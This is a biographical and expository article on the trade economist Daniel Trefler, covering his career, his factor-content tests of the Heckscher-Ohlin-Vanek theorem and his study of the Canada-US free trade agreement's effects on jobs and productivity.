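# Daniel Trefler: trade economist at the University of Toronto and writer on artificial intelligence

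## Education, posts, policy work and honours

Daniel Trefler (born 1959) is a Canadian economist who studies international trade. He is a professor at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, where he holds the J. Douglas and Ruth Grant Chair in Competitiveness and Prosperity. He became known for two studies. The first, from 1995, found that countries trade far less in the services of their labour, land and capital than the standard theory predicts. The second, from 2004, measured how the 1989 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States affected Canadian industry and its workers. Since 2017 he has also written about artificial intelligence.

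Much of what governments want to know about AI is trade economics. They want to know whether the industry will settle in one or two countries, whether a subsidy can draw it to a third, and whether rules on where companies keep data protect citizens or only domestic firms. Economists have had similar arguments about aircraft and semiconductors for decades, and Trefler has spent much of his career testing the confident answers against data.

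### Comparative advantage, tariffs and free trade agreements

A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to produce it than another country does. In an invented example, a Canadian worker can make either 4 tonnes of paper or 2 machines in a month, and an American worker can make either 5 tonnes of paper or 10 machines. The American is better at both, but Canada has the comparative advantage in paper because it gives up half a machine for each tonne, while the United States gives up two machines. If one Canadian switches from machines to paper for the month, and one American switches from paper to machines for half of it, the two countries together produce 1.5 more tonnes of paper and 3 more machines. Both countries gain from trading paper for machines at any price between half a machine and two machines per tonne.

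Each country gains as a whole, but Canadians who used to make machines may well be worse off, at least for a while. Much of Trefler's research is about these workers.

A tariff is a tax on imports. If Canada puts a 10 percent tariff on a $100 machine, Canadian buyers pay about $110, and Canadian machine makers can also charge up to $110. The makers and the treasury gain, while buyers lose. In the textbook case of a country too small to affect world prices, buyers lose more than the makers and the treasury gain, because some machines now come from domestic plants that use more than $100 of resources to make them, and some buyers go without a machine.

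Members of a free trade agreement remove tariffs on one another's goods, often in steps over several years, but each keeps its own tariffs on everyone else. Canada's agreement with the United States took effect in 1989. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) added Mexico in 1994, and the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA) replaced it in 2020. Canada also has the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) with the European Union. The later agreements also cover investment, patents and the movement of data.

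### Studies and university posts

Trefler grew up in Toronto. He earned a BA in economics and mathematics at the University of Toronto in 1982, an MPhil at Cambridge in 1983 and a PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1989.

Accounts of the next few years differ slightly. On his own page at the Rotman School of Management, Trefler writes that he began teaching at Toronto in 1989 and joined Rotman in 1997, with two years at the University of Chicago in between. The fuller list of posts in the Rotman School of Management's *Daniel Trefler* begins in 1988, when he became a lecturer in Toronto's economics department, a year before he finished his doctorate. He became an assistant professor there in 1990 and an associate professor in July 1994. His post at Chicago's Harris School of public policy, from 1994 to 1996, was a visiting one, so he seems to have kept his place at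 Toronto while he was away. *Daniel Trefler, Rotman School, University of Toronto* (2012), a speaker's biography from the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto policy institute, gives the same dates for Chicago and for his return in 1997. The gap between Chicago and Rotman could have been anything from a few weeks to a year.

In 2004 Trefler became a Canada Research Chair, a professorship funded by the federal government. Rotman lists two terms, 2004 to 2010 and 2010 to 2017. The University of Toronto economics department's page, *Daniel Trefler*, gives 2003 for the chair, perhaps the year it was awarded rather than the year it began. The newest biographies list him only as the Chair in Competitiveness and Prosperity, which suggests that the federal term ended and the named chair continued, although Rotman's press office was still using the federal title in 2023. He still teaches, and the department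 listed him for a course on international trade in the fall of 2025.

In *Daniel Trefler*, the Canadian Economics Association divides Trefler's research into four waves. In the 1990s he tested the prevailing trade models against what countries actually trade. In the 2000s he turned from countries to firms, studying how trade agreements affect their productivity and workers. In the 2010s he studied how trade affects the way a society governs itself, and the current, fourth wave is about AI. The waves overlap somewhat. His first paper on the Canada-US agreement dates from 1997, and in 2016 he returned to studying whole countries in a paper with John Sutton on how a country's income relates to the goods it exports.

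The best-known work from the third wave, the least expected of the four, is a 2014 paper with Diego Puga on how long-distance trade changed the institutions of medieval Venice. CIFAR, a research institute to which he belonged for about two decades, mentions two more such projects in its profile *Daniel Trefler*. One is on what collapsing sugar prices did to coercive institutions in the Caribbean after slavery, and the other is on whether foreign investment in China has changed the protection of intellectual property there.

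### CIFAR, the NBER and the journals

That institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), gathers researchers from many universities into long-running programmes, each on one broad question. The governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec support it, along with foundations, companies and private donors. CIFAR funds each programme for five years and renews most at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. People who work on AI know CIFAR for the neural networks programme that Geoffrey Hinton led from 2004, but Trefler was one of its economists.

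Trefler joined CIFAR in 1998 or 1999. CIFAR's *Daniel Trefler receives Killam Prize* (April 2016) puts his time there at nearly 18 years, while his department dates a CIFAR fellowship to 1999. He was first in the economic growth programme, according to an early biography from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation in London. CIFAR launched its programme on Institutions, Organizations and Growth in 2004, and Trefler became a fellow of it. According to CIFAR's *Institutions, Organizations & Growth*, members studied why some countries are rich and others poor, and looked for answers in political institutions, laws and cultural norms. They included Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and George Akerlof, as well as political scientists and anthropologists. Trefler's research on Venice fits this programme much better than a conventional trade seminar.

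Trefler's most recent biographies no longer mention CIFAR, and his fellowship there has very probably ended. The institute's website still lists him among the programme's fellows, but it also lists young scholars whose terms ended in 2018 and 2019, so the page appears to be out of date. A team led by the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton reviewed the programme over a weekend in autumn 2018 (CIFAR, 2018). *Three longstanding CIFAR researchers recognized with the 2025 Nobel Prize in Economics* (Khan, 2025) describes the institute's economics programmes as "former" and gives 2020 as the last year for two of the members, Aghion and Joel Mokyr. Their dates suggest that Trefler also left in 2020.

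Trefler is still affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large American network of academic economists. Much of the field's new work first circulates in NBER working papers. Sources differ on his title there. The International Growth Centre's biography lists him as a Faculty Research Fellow, while the C.D. Howe Institute's 2012 biography lists him as a Research Associate, the NBER's usual term for its senior members. The Canadian Economics Association lists him as a "Senior Research Fellow", which is the title Rotman gives for his CIFAR post, so someone may have mixed up the two.

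Trefler was a co-editor of the *Journal of International Economics*, the main specialist journal in his field, from 2005 to 2014. He also sat on the editorial board of the *Journal of Economic Literature* from 2010 to 2013. *Dan Trefler*, a page from the Munk School, the university's school of global affairs, lists him as co-editor of both journals. His own page, which is the more reliable source, lists him only as a board member of the second.

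### Policy work

The same caution is useful with published accounts of Trefler's policy work, because nearly all of them come from institutions that employ him, host his talks or give him prizes.

Trefler's memberships are well documented, since several organisations list them independently. He joined Ontario's Task Force on Competitiveness, Productivity and Economic Progress in 2003, according to his department, and advised its research arm, the Institute for Competitiveness and Prosperity. In 2012, according to the C.D. Howe Institute, he was doing much of his research on Canadian competitiveness with both bodies. He sat on the academic advisory board of the federal foreign affairs and trade department, now Global Affairs Canada. He also organised a conference on offshore outsourcing with money from Industry Canada, another federal department, and edited the book on the subject that the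 department and Rotman published in 2010. More recently he has served on the C.D. Howe Institute's advisory council on international economic policy and on its new working group on the trade crisis.

Accounts of his part in the agreement with the European Union differ. According to the Rotman School of Management's longer biography, he "helped to frame the document that launched" the agreement. In a later press release, the Rotman School of Management (2023) credited him with helping to inform the department's work on it. The Munk School describes a larger role, in which he "oversaw the economic research that backstopped the CETA negotiations". None of the three accounts identifies the document or the research. It is safe to believe that he advised the department on the economics of the deal, because all three agree on that, but the claim that he oversaw the research rests on one undated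 biography.

Sources give even less detail about Trefler's other work for the federal government. Rotman says he consulted on the renegotiation of NAFTA, and the Canadian Economics Association says he also advised on foreign investment, China and reviving the World Trade Organization (WTO). The association also reports that the WTO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Britain's Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences have sought his guidance on international AI regulation.

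Rotman says that Trefler's research was "instrumental in the design and pursuit of trade agreements." This may be true, but Rotman doesn't name any agreement or clause that his research changed.

Trefler has also written about early childhood, which is outside his usual field. He wrote a newspaper article, *Treating Children Well Strengthens a Nation*, in 2004. His 2009 article in the journal *Paediatrics & Child Health* won the 2010 Noni MacDonald Award, which the Canadian Paediatric Society gives for an article that has had a good effect on paediatrics.

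His interest in children goes with a wider view of policy, which he set out in *Innis Lecture* (Trefler, 2008). There he attacked what he called the myth that the American path is the only one to prosperity and that a country which takes it must abandon its most disadvantaged people. He pointed out that Canada's output per person had fallen by almost 20 percent relative to that of the United States over three decades. He wanted policies that would raise incomes broadly, and denied that Canadians had to choose between prosperity and a caring society. His research grants show a similar concern, and one that ran from 2000 to 2003 was titled "International Trade as if People Matter".

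### Honours

Trefler has received all three of what Rotman calls the major awards of the Canadian Economics Association. The Harry Johnson Prize is for the best paper of the year in the *Canadian Journal of Economics*. Noel Gaston and Trefler won it for a 1997 paper on how the trade agreement with the United States affected Canadian labour. The John Rae Prize goes every two years to the Canadian economist with the best research record over the previous five years. Trefler shared it in 2000 with Shouyong Shi of Queen's University. The third award is an invitation to give the Innis Lecture, one of the Special Lectures at the association's annual conference, which honours the economist Harold Innis. Trefler gave it in 2008.

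Trefler gave the 2011 Ohlin Lecture at the Stockholm School of Economics. The lectures honour Bertil Ohlin, the Swedish economist who helped to build the theory that countries export goods that make heavy use of whatever they have in abundance. Trefler's best-known paper had reported that the data fit that theory's predictions badly. He spoke on "International Trade and Institutional Dynamics", the subject of his third wave of research. Later speakers have also turned to AI: Acemoglu lectured on it in 2024, and Richard Baldwin's 2025 lecture was titled "From Gunboats to GenAI".

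Trefler received two awards within a week of each other in April 2016. One was the Killam Prize, a $100,000 award that the Canada Council for the Arts gives for exceptional career achievement in academia. Five people won the prize that year, and Rotman often calls it Canada's Nobel Prize. The other was the Bank of Canada's Fellowship Award, which funds future research in areas that matter to the bank's mandate. It provided up to $90,000 a year for up to five years, subject to annual review (Bank of Canada, 2016). The bank's governor, Stephen Poloz, singled out Trefler's work on exports, investment and productivity. The bank renewed the fellowship in 2021.

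The first of Trefler's honours to be linked to AI came in 2023, when the fellows of the Royal Society of Canada, the national academy, elected him to join them. Election recognises outstanding scholarly, scientific or artistic achievement. Rotman's announcement attributed his election to his research on international trade, innovation, inequality and AI. By then he had been researching AI for about six years and trade for more than thirty. The wording is the school's, so it is weak evidence of the electors' reasons. The Canadian Economics Association named him a Fellow in 2025, a title it reserves for the most prominent economists who have spent a significant part of their careers in Canada. In March 2026 Trefler gave the W.A. Mackintosh Lecture, on AI, at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. The poster for Queen's University's *Masters of Scale* (2026) introduced him as an adviser on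 the international governance of AI and on trade agreements.

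## Why countries trade less than theory predicts

Trefler's best-known paper tests the theory of the Swedish economists Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin, which traces comparative advantage to a country's factors of production: its land, capital and various types of labour. A country with plenty of land and few workers can grow wheat cheaply, so it exports wheat and imports goods that take a lot of labour to make. The theory clearly predicts who exports what when there are two goods and two factors, but often makes no clear prediction for the thousands of goods that real countries trade.

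In 1968 Jaroslav Vanek treated trade in goods as trade in the services of the factors that made them. A country that exports wheat, for example, is in effect exporting the use of its land. Heckscher-Ohlin theory may not predict whether a land-rich country will export wheat or beef, but it does predict how much land the country's exports will embody, minus the land embodied in its imports. This net amount is the factor content of trade, and the prediction is the Heckscher-Ohlin-Vanek (HOV) theorem.

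### The theorem

Suppose every country has the same technology and goods cross borders freely and at no cost. If countries' stocks of factors are not too different, competition in goods then equalises wages and the returns to land and capital everywhere. Producers facing the same prices choose the same mix of inputs, so a tonne of steel takes the same labour and capital to make in every country.

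Suppose also that people everywhere have the same tastes, and that rich and poor divide their budgets in the same way. A country that does 10 percent of the world's spending then buys 10 percent of every good. In doing so it consumes the services of 10 percent of the world's stock of every factor, and it must export the services of whatever it has beyond that. For each factor,

F = V − sW

where F is the country's predicted net export of the factor's services, V is its own stock, s is its share of world spending and W is the world's stock. If a country has 20 of the world's 100 units of skilled labour and does 10 percent of the spending, it should export the services of 20 − 0.10 × 100 = 10 units. If it has only 4 of the world's 100 units of farmland, it should import the services of 6.

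To test this, economists also need to measure F from trade itself. They multiply a country's net exports of each good by the amount of the factor used, directly or indirectly, to make it. MIT's lecture notes *14.581 International Trade* (2013) give the example of a pair of shoes, whose capital content includes the capital used to make the rubber. Economists then compare the result with V − sW. Decades later, Trefler returned to factor abundance to isolate AI's effect on exports of mobile apps.

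### Leontief's paradox

Wassily Leontief made the first serious attempt to test the theory in 1953, with a new table of each American industry's inputs in 1947. American exports took $13,700 of capital per worker to produce, while imports would have taken $18,200 if they had been made in the United States. Economists believed the country was rich in capital, so they expected its exports to need more capital per worker than its imports.

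Edward Leamer showed in 1980 that Leontief had made the wrong comparison. With unbalanced trade, or with more than two factors, a country can be a net exporter of both capital and labour, as the United States was in 1947. The right test is whether a country uses more capital per worker in what it produces than in what it consumes, and the United States passed that test on Leontief's own data. But Davis and Weinstein recount in their survey *The Factor Content of Trade* that Leamer's version implied that Americans spent less per worker than the rest of the world, which was false. The paradox also reappeared in data for 1958 and disappeared again in data for 1972.

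In 1987 Harry Bowen, Leamer and Leo Sveikauskas ran a much larger test, with 27 countries and 12 factors. The theorem correctly predicted whether a country was a net exporter or a net importer of a factor's services in 61 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. Flaws in the data partly explain this poor result. American output multiplied by American input requirements should equal the American capital stock, but in their figures it was more than double.

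### Counting productive workers

Leontief had suggested that his paradox could be explained if American workers were more productive than others, because the United States would then have more labour than a headcount shows. Trefler took up this idea in *International Factor Price Differences: Leontief Was Right!* (1993). He gave each factor in each country its own productivity level, so that an hour of work half as productive as an American hour counted as half an hour. He then solved for the productivity levels that would make the HOV equations hold exactly.

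Such a set of numbers always exists, so the perfect fit was no evidence for the theorem. The test was whether the numbers were plausible as productivities, and they mostly were. Only 10 of 384 were negative, which a productivity cannot be. Most were below the American level, and those for labour corresponded closely to actual wages.

Xavier Gabaix found a serious problem with this in an unpublished 1997 paper. If measured factor trade were zero everywhere, the equations would require each country's share of the world's effective labour to equal its share of world spending. The productivity that achieves this is roughly income per worker, which rises with wages anyway. According to Davis and Weinstein, Gabaix also reran the exercise with the sign of measured trade reversed and got nearly the same productivities, so the trade data evidently had very little effect on the results.

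A second objection came from production data. If one country's capital is a tenth as productive as another's, every industry there should need ten times as much capital per unit of output. Fisher and Marshall (2010), in *Leontief Was Not Right After All*, tested this kind of pattern against data on input use by industry and strongly rejected it. The 1993 paper still makes a good case that productivity differs between countries, but it is much weaker evidence that the theorem explains trade.

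### The missing trade

Trefler's next paper, *The Case of the Missing Trade and Other Mysteries* (1995), went back to the unadjusted theorem. It used 1983 data on nine factors in 33 countries, from Bangladesh to the United States, which gave 297 predictions. Xu and Li's *Factor Productivity and Global Trade* (2005) reports that the theorem got the direction of trade right in about half of them. When Trefler gave more weight to larger flows, the share rose to 71 percent.

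Earlier researchers had mostly stopped at showing that the theorem failed. Trefler examined how it failed by plotting each error against the prediction. If the theorem had been right apart from random noise, the points would have scattered around a flat line at zero error. Instead, they clustered along the line where measured factor trade is zero. The variance of measured factor trade was only 3.2 percent of the variance of the predictions. The square root of that ratio puts the typical measured flow at about 18 percent of its predicted size, so a country predicted to export the services of 10 units of skilled labour would export those of about 2. Countries were trading plenty of goods, but their exports and imports appeared to embody much the same factors.

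The other mystery was that poor countries appeared abundant in nearly every factor and rich countries scarce in nearly every one. The theorem defines a country as abundant in a factor if its share of the world's stock of that factor exceeds its share of world spending. By this definition, the correlation between income per person and the number of abundant factors was −0.89. This pattern cannot be right, because a country that exported the services of all its factors on balance would have a large trade surplus, and the poor countries in the sample did not have unusually large imbalances. The likely explanation is that factors were counted without adjusting for their productivity. A country with 1 percent of the world's spending and 4 percent of its workers appears abundant in labour, but it is not if its workers produce a quarter as much as the average.

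So Trefler brought productivity back, this time with far fewer numbers. In one version each country had a single productivity level for all its factors. In another he simply set that level by income per person relative to the United States, which left nothing to estimate. He also allowed for home bias, the tendency of consumers to buy domestic goods more often than the theorem implies, whether from taste or because trade is costly. People who buy mostly domestic goods consume mostly the services of domestic factors, which reduces the trade that the theorem predicts. These are the results as MIT gives them:

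| Version of the theorem | Correlation of income with number of abundant factors (ideal: near 0) | Variance of measured trade ÷ variance of predicted (ideal: 1) | Correct signs, weighted by size (ideal: 1) | Correlation of measured and predicted trade (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −0.89 | 0.032 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| One estimated productivity level per country | −0.17 | 0.486 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
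| Productivity set by income | −0.10 | 0.330 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Home bias only | −0.42 | 3.057 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Productivity set by income, plus home bias | −0.18 | 2.226 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The last version does best on most tests, according to *Heckscher-Ohlin Empirics (II)* (2013), slides from the same MIT course. It predicts nearly all the signs correctly and mostly removes the odd pattern of rich and poor countries. But its variance ratio is 2.226, which means the predictions vary less than half as much as the measured flows, so home bias has cut predicted trade too far.

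Gabaix's point also applies here. Using income to set productivity makes each country's effective workforce roughly proportional to its spending, so predicted trade in labour shrinks towards zero, close to the measured values. Agreement between the predicted and measured signs is better evidence, because shrinking a prediction does not change its sign. That evidence still calls for some caution, since Trefler estimated 24 home-bias parameters from the same data.

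### Conway's comment

Patrick Conway, of the University of North Carolina, published a comment on the paper in the *American Economic Review*, where the paper had appeared. Conway called Trefler's article important, and in *The Case of the Missing Trade* (2002) he reworked it using data from Trefler. He objected to how Trefler measured factor scarcity, the V − sW side of the equation. Adjusting that measure made the theorem's sign predictions more accurate, so part of the failure Trefler reported may have come from how he measured scarcity. Conway also simulated how the sign test behaves statistically.

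The sign test deserves some suspicion because it treats a small miss near zero the same as an enormous one. A country whose stocks are close to the world average can therefore fail often for no important reason. Because it ignores size, the test is also of little use for assessing missing trade. Even if more of the signs were correct, measured flows would still be a fraction of their predicted volume.

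### How far later work has explained it

Economists now have a fairly good account of which way factor services flow. They have had more trouble with the volume.

Differences in how countries produce goods explain much of the gap. Davis, Weinstein and colleagues (1997), in *Using International and Japanese Regional Data...*, tested the theorem's production and consumption halves separately. Japanese input requirements predicted other countries' use of labour and capital poorly, though they did better for richer countries. They were much more accurate for regions within Japan, partly because the Japanese figures are an average of those regions. Japanese regions also consumed goods in very similar proportions. Yet trade still fell short of the prediction when the researchers assumed that the rest of the world used Japanese techniques. The results improved greatly when they dropped the assumption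 that factor prices are equal everywhere.

According to Nishioka, this matters so much because American producers use on average ten times as much capital relative to labour as Chinese producers do. Within the United States, the most capital-intensive manufacturing industry, chemicals, is only about twice as capital-intensive as clothing. An economist who applies American input requirements to a Chinese shirt therefore counts a lot of machinery that nobody used and misses much of the labour. The two countries then seem to trade goods made with similar proportions of capital and labour.

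The most complete correction of the theorem is Davis and Weinstein's *An Account of Global Factor Trade* (2001), which uses separate production data for ten rich countries and combines 20 others into a "rest of the world". It covers only capital and labour, and relaxes one assumption at a time. When they assumed that every country used American techniques, the theorem predicted 32 percent of signs correctly, and the variance ratio was 0.0005. Adding a general productivity adjustment and letting techniques in traded industries vary with a country's capital per worker raised the share of correct signs to 86 percent, but the variance ratio only to 0.07.

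They then allowed the same variation in industries that do not trade. A capital-rich country uses more capital per worker in these industries too, which leaves less of it for exports than V − sW suggests. This brought the ratio to 0.19, and making the rest of the world fit the same model of production raised it to 0.38. Adding trade costs raised it to 0.69, with 91 percent of signs correct. For this step they estimated demand from actual trade flows, using countries' sizes and the distances between them, which they acknowledged was a substantial departure from the usual theory.

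They also disagreed with Trefler about productivity. Allowing one productivity level per country raised the variance ratio from 0.032 to 0.486 in his data but from 0.0005 to 0.008 in theirs, and they concluded that the adjustment had "done next to nothing" for the trade model. The results probably differ partly because Trefler chose his productivity levels to fit trade, whereas they estimated theirs from production. This can't fully explain the difference, because his income-based version involved no fitting and still reached 0.330. The samples were also very different, and his included many more poor countries individually.

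Xu and Li tried Trefler's 1993 proposal to measure each factor by what it earns. In a preliminary draft covering 78 countries and country groups in 1997, they got 78 percent of signs right and a correlation of 0.81 between measured and predicted trade. But the variance ratio was 0.447, and poor countries still tended to look abundant in too many factors.

Trefler's work with Susan Chun Zhu made him more cautious about simple fixes to the theory. According to Xu and Li, the two concluded in 2000 that differences in technique "cannot by themselves salvage the HOV theorem". Their later paper, *The Structure of Factor Content Predictions* (2010), dealt with parts and materials that cross borders. Most tests had assumed that countries trade only finished goods. MIT credits Trefler and Zhu with showing that this assumption matters and proposing ways to do without it. A car exported from Canada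 may contain steel made with American labour, so researchers have to trace inputs back through every country that supplied them to count that labour correctly. *Relativity in Trade Theory* (2006) reports better predictions of the direction and volume of trade when researchers measure factor content by country of origin.

More recently, Morrow and Trefler found that factor content varies between countries mainly because countries have different stocks of factors, as Heckscher and Ohlin would have expected, and because their producers use different amounts of each factor per dollar of output. Those amounts depend on technology and on local factor prices. Their explanation keeps part of the old theory but drops its assumption that all countries produce in the same way.

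Some economists doubt that these revisions to HOV really test the theory. Bernhofen (2005), in *The Empirics of Comparative Advantage*, argues that the HOV relationship is not a refutable proposition. Davis and Weinstein concede part of the point in their survey. With no clear rival theory to test against, researchers mostly compare versions of HOV with one another, and one version will fit best even if it explains very little. That is a good reason to put more weight on the absolute size of the remaining errors than on which version fits best.

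## What the Canada-US free trade agreement did to jobs and productivity

Trefler's tests of factor content compared countries within a single year, so they could not show what happens when a government changes its trade policy. The free trade agreement between Canada and the United States, which took effect on 1 January 1989, let him compare the periods before and after such a change. His main paper on the agreement, *The Long and Short of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*, appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2004.

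### Why the agreement made a good test

Economists had already studied freer trade and productivity in Chile, Mexico, India and other developing countries. Governments there often cut tariffs during an economic crisis and alongside other market reforms, which makes it hard to tell what the tariff cuts did. Canada and the United States cut theirs without a crisis or wider reforms. Canada's approval of the deal was also far from certain, as Kovak and Morrow (2024) note in *The Long-Run Labor Market Effects of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*, so companies had little reason to adjust in advance.

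Both countries cut tariffs, so Trefler could study the effects of new competition at home and new customers abroad. The cuts varied widely between industries. In 1988 Canada's average tariff on American manufactures was 8.1 percent, and the American average on Canadian goods was 4 percent. But one in four Canadian industries had a tariff above 10 percent, and nearly all of these paid low wages and earned thin margins. By 1996 the tariff advantage Canada gave American producers over other foreign producers had grown by 33 percentage points for beer, 16 for women's dresses and 5 for poultry products. All these industries went through the same recession with the same exchange rate, so Trefler could compare those that lost more protection with those that lost less.

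### How the comparison works

Trefler used data on 213 manufacturing industries and 3,801 plants. For each industry he calculated average yearly growth in employment, productivity and other outcomes from 1980 to 1986, and again from 1988 to 1996. He then subtracted the first rate from the second. An industry in steady decline shrinks at the same rate in both periods, so the subtraction removes its long-run trend.

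The main difficulty was separating the agreement's effects from those of the recession of the early 1990s. By 1993 Canadian manufacturing had almost 400,000 fewer workers than in 1988, a fall of 17 percent, and many Canadians blamed the agreement. Trefler chose his two periods partly to account for the recession. Each began a year before a business-cycle peak, entered a deep recession in its third year and ended during a long expansion. He also estimated how strongly each industry usually responded to changes in output and the exchange rate, and he used the same industry's growth in the United States to account for shocks common to both countries, such as a jump in oil prices.

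In simplified notation, his equation is

G = θ + aC + bU + cA + dB + error

where G is the change in an industry's growth rate between the two periods. C and U measure the Canadian and American tariff cuts, A is the change in the growth of the same American industry, and B is the change that business conditions would predict. The constant θ is whatever happened to all industries alike. Trefler wanted a and b, the effects of the two countries' tariff cuts.

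Suppose employment in an industry grew by 1 percent a year in the first period and shrank by 2 percent a year in the second, so G is −3 points. If growth in its American counterpart slowed by 2 points, then under Trefler's estimate of 0.15 for c, shared shocks would account for 0.3 points of the fall. The tariff cuts, business conditions, the common shift and chance would account for the other 2.7.

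The equation for plants also includes each plant's age and its size, pay and productivity in 1980. It covers only plants that existed throughout the period and filled out a detailed survey. Plants that filled out that survey were on average more than twice as large as those that got the short form.

### Jobs lost and productivity gained

Trefler reported the effects of each country's tariff cuts on the third of industries where those cuts were deepest. Nearly half of the 71 industries with the deepest Canadian cuts were also among the 71 with the deepest American cuts. The table gives his main estimates for the whole period from 1988 to 1996.

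| Outcome | Canadian cuts, most affected industries | US cuts, most affected industries | Both cuts, all manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, industry data | −12% | −3% (not significant) | −5% |
| Employment, plant data | −12% | 0% | −4% |
| Labour productivity, industry data | +15% | +4% (not significant) | +6% |
| Labour productivity, plant data | +8% (weakly significant) | +14% | +7% |

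The 5 percent fall in manufacturing employment equals about 100,000 jobs. That is a large number, but much smaller than the loss of almost 400,000 that the agreement's opponents could cite in 1993.

The Canadian cuts raised average productivity by 15 percent at the industry level but only 8 percent within plants. The gap suggests that part of the industry gain came from the least productive plants closing or shrinking, which raises the average even if no plant improves. Trefler attributed at least half of the 15 percent to this. The American cuts had the reverse pattern, with a gain of 14 percent within plants and little change in the industry average. Trefler thought the likely reason was that better access to the American market encouraged new plants to open, and young plants tend to be less productive.

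These estimates are fairly imprecise. Trefler's standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 22 percent for the 12 percent job loss, and 6 to 24 percent for the 15 percent productivity gain. The estimates could also be biased if governments had protected industries that were already likely to decline. To check this, he used instrumental variables, which are related to the supposed cause and affect the outcome only through it. He chose industry characteristics from 1980, such as wages and employment. The estimated job loss doubled to 24 percent, but was too uncertain to distinguish from zero or from his original estimate. He kept the simpler method. The check is reassuring about the direction of the effect, but not very informative about its size.

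The tariff cuts raised average annual earnings in Canadian manufacturing by about 3 percent over eight years, although many people had expected competition from the less unionised southern US states to push wages down. Some of the increase may have come from lower-paid workers leaving. Job tenure rose most in the industries with the deepest tariff cuts, which suggests that newer workers, who tend to earn less, left first. Trefler acknowledged that if the whole 5 percent rise in earnings from the Canadian tariff cuts reflected a more skilled workforce, the productivity gain in the most affected industries would be 10 percent instead of 15.

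His evidence that the job losses were temporary is weaker. The share of Canadians in work was 62 percent in both April 1988 and April 2002. Manufacturing employment rose 9.1 percent in Canada between those dates, but fell 12.9 percent in the United States and 9.7 percent in Japan. Trefler concluded from this, "albeit not conclusively", that other parts of manufacturing had replaced the lost jobs within ten years. But these are national totals, and a cheaper Canadian dollar could have produced much of the recovery. They also can't show whether the people who lost jobs found new ones. The New York Times' *What happened when two rich countries liberalized trade?* (2005) omitted his caveat and presented the recovery as one of his findings.

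### What changed between versions

Trefler had published two earlier versions under the same title. In the 1999 version, for Industry Canada, employment in the most affected industries fell by 18 percent and labour productivity rose by 3.2 percent a year, or about 29 percent over eight years. In the 2001 version, an NBER working paper, he lowered these estimates to 15 percent for employment and 17 percent for productivity. The working paper's abstract gives the 17 percent as 1.0 percent a year, evidently a slip, since NBER's *Canada Free Trade Agreement* (2001) gives 2.1. The estimates for manufacturing as a whole barely changed.

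The drop from 15 to 12 percent between the 2001 and 2004 versions is well within the margin of error. The explanation for the productivity gain changed more. In 2001 Trefler lacked good plant data, and he ruled out a shift of market share towards more productive plants. He attributed half of the gain to plants opening and closing and to rising technical efficiency. Statistics Canada then gave him access to plant records, which his student Alla Lileeva analysed in Ottawa, and he overhauled the paper in response to two anonymous referees. In the 2004 version, he attributed a large part of the gain to shifts in market share.

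Trefler wrote that the new results superseded those of his prize-winning 1997 paper with Noel Gaston, which had found only a modest effect on employment and none on earnings. He criticized the earlier paper for using much broader industry categories, which hide high tariffs by averaging them with low ones, and for treating each year as independent, although bad years for employment usually come in a row.

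### Whether Canada gained overall

Comparing industries is a good way to find which ones gained and which lost, but it is less suited to measuring the total effect. The constant θ absorbs anything that affected all industries equally. If workers who left clothing factories found jobs in industries with no tariff cuts, for example, employment in those industries would rise, widening the gap with clothing, and the estimate of 100,000 lost jobs would overstate the net loss. The study also leaves out services and the agreement's rules on investment and disputes because, as Trefler explained in 1999, manufacturing tariffs were among the few parts of the agreement he could easily measure.

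Even with the productivity gains, the agreement may not have produced a net benefit, because a preferential agreement can lead a country to buy from a higher-cost supplier. Suppose a Korean shirt costs $20 and an American one $22. With a 15 percent tariff on both, Canadians buy the Korean shirt for $23. If only the American shirt becomes duty-free, they switch to it and pay $22. Buyers save $1, but the treasury loses $3 in tariff revenue. Economists call this trade diversion, as opposed to trade creation, where imports replace more expensive domestic goods.

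Trefler used a condition derived by the economist Pravin Krishna to test whether the agreement had created more trade than it diverted. In the most affected industries, the Canadian tariff cuts raised imports from the United States by 0.54 in logarithms (about 70 percent) and lowered imports from elsewhere by 0.40 (about a third). The United States supplied 80 percent of Canadian imports, so the weighted result is 0.8 × 0.54 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.35, and a positive result means that creation outweighed diversion. He also found no sign that import prices had risen, and concluded that the agreement had probably raised total welfare.

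That conclusion depends on treating the country as a single "representative" Canadian, whose gains as a shopper can cancel losses as a worker. The gains and losses often fall on different people, and the formula does not count months spent out of work. Trefler centred the paper on the conflict between the displaced workers and owners of struggling plants who bore the short-run costs, and the consumers and efficient plants that received the long-run gains. He complained that economists usually studied one side or the other, which biased their verdicts on free trade, and he denied having found a "silver bullet" for either camp.

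### Which plants gained

The 14 percent gain among exporting industries did not explain why plants had improved. Productive plants are more likely to export, so simply comparing exporters with other plants cannot show that exporting made them more productive. In *Improved Access to Foreign Markets Raises Plant-level Productivity…For Some Plants*, Lileeva and Trefler (2010) addressed this problem by calculating the American tariff cut for each plant and using it as an instrumental variable for changes in the plant's exports. Plants that started exporting or exported more because of the cuts raised their labour productivity, introduced more new products and adopted more advanced manufacturing technology.

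The gains went mainly to plants that had been less productive beforehand. Suppose an upgrade costs $100,000 and saves $1 per unit. A plant that sells 80,000 units in Canada would lose money on it, but with another 40,000 sales in the United States the upgrade would pay for itself. The savings may in turn make exporting worthwhile. A plant that is already very productive can often export without the upgrade, so a tariff cut affects its plans less.

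Some of these gains came at the expense of other Canadian plants. Lileeva also found that the American tariff cuts raised employment at exporters and sharply reduced it at non-exporters, because exporters also expanded in the Canadian market. The near-zero employment effect in the 2004 study is therefore the net result of large movements in opposite directions.

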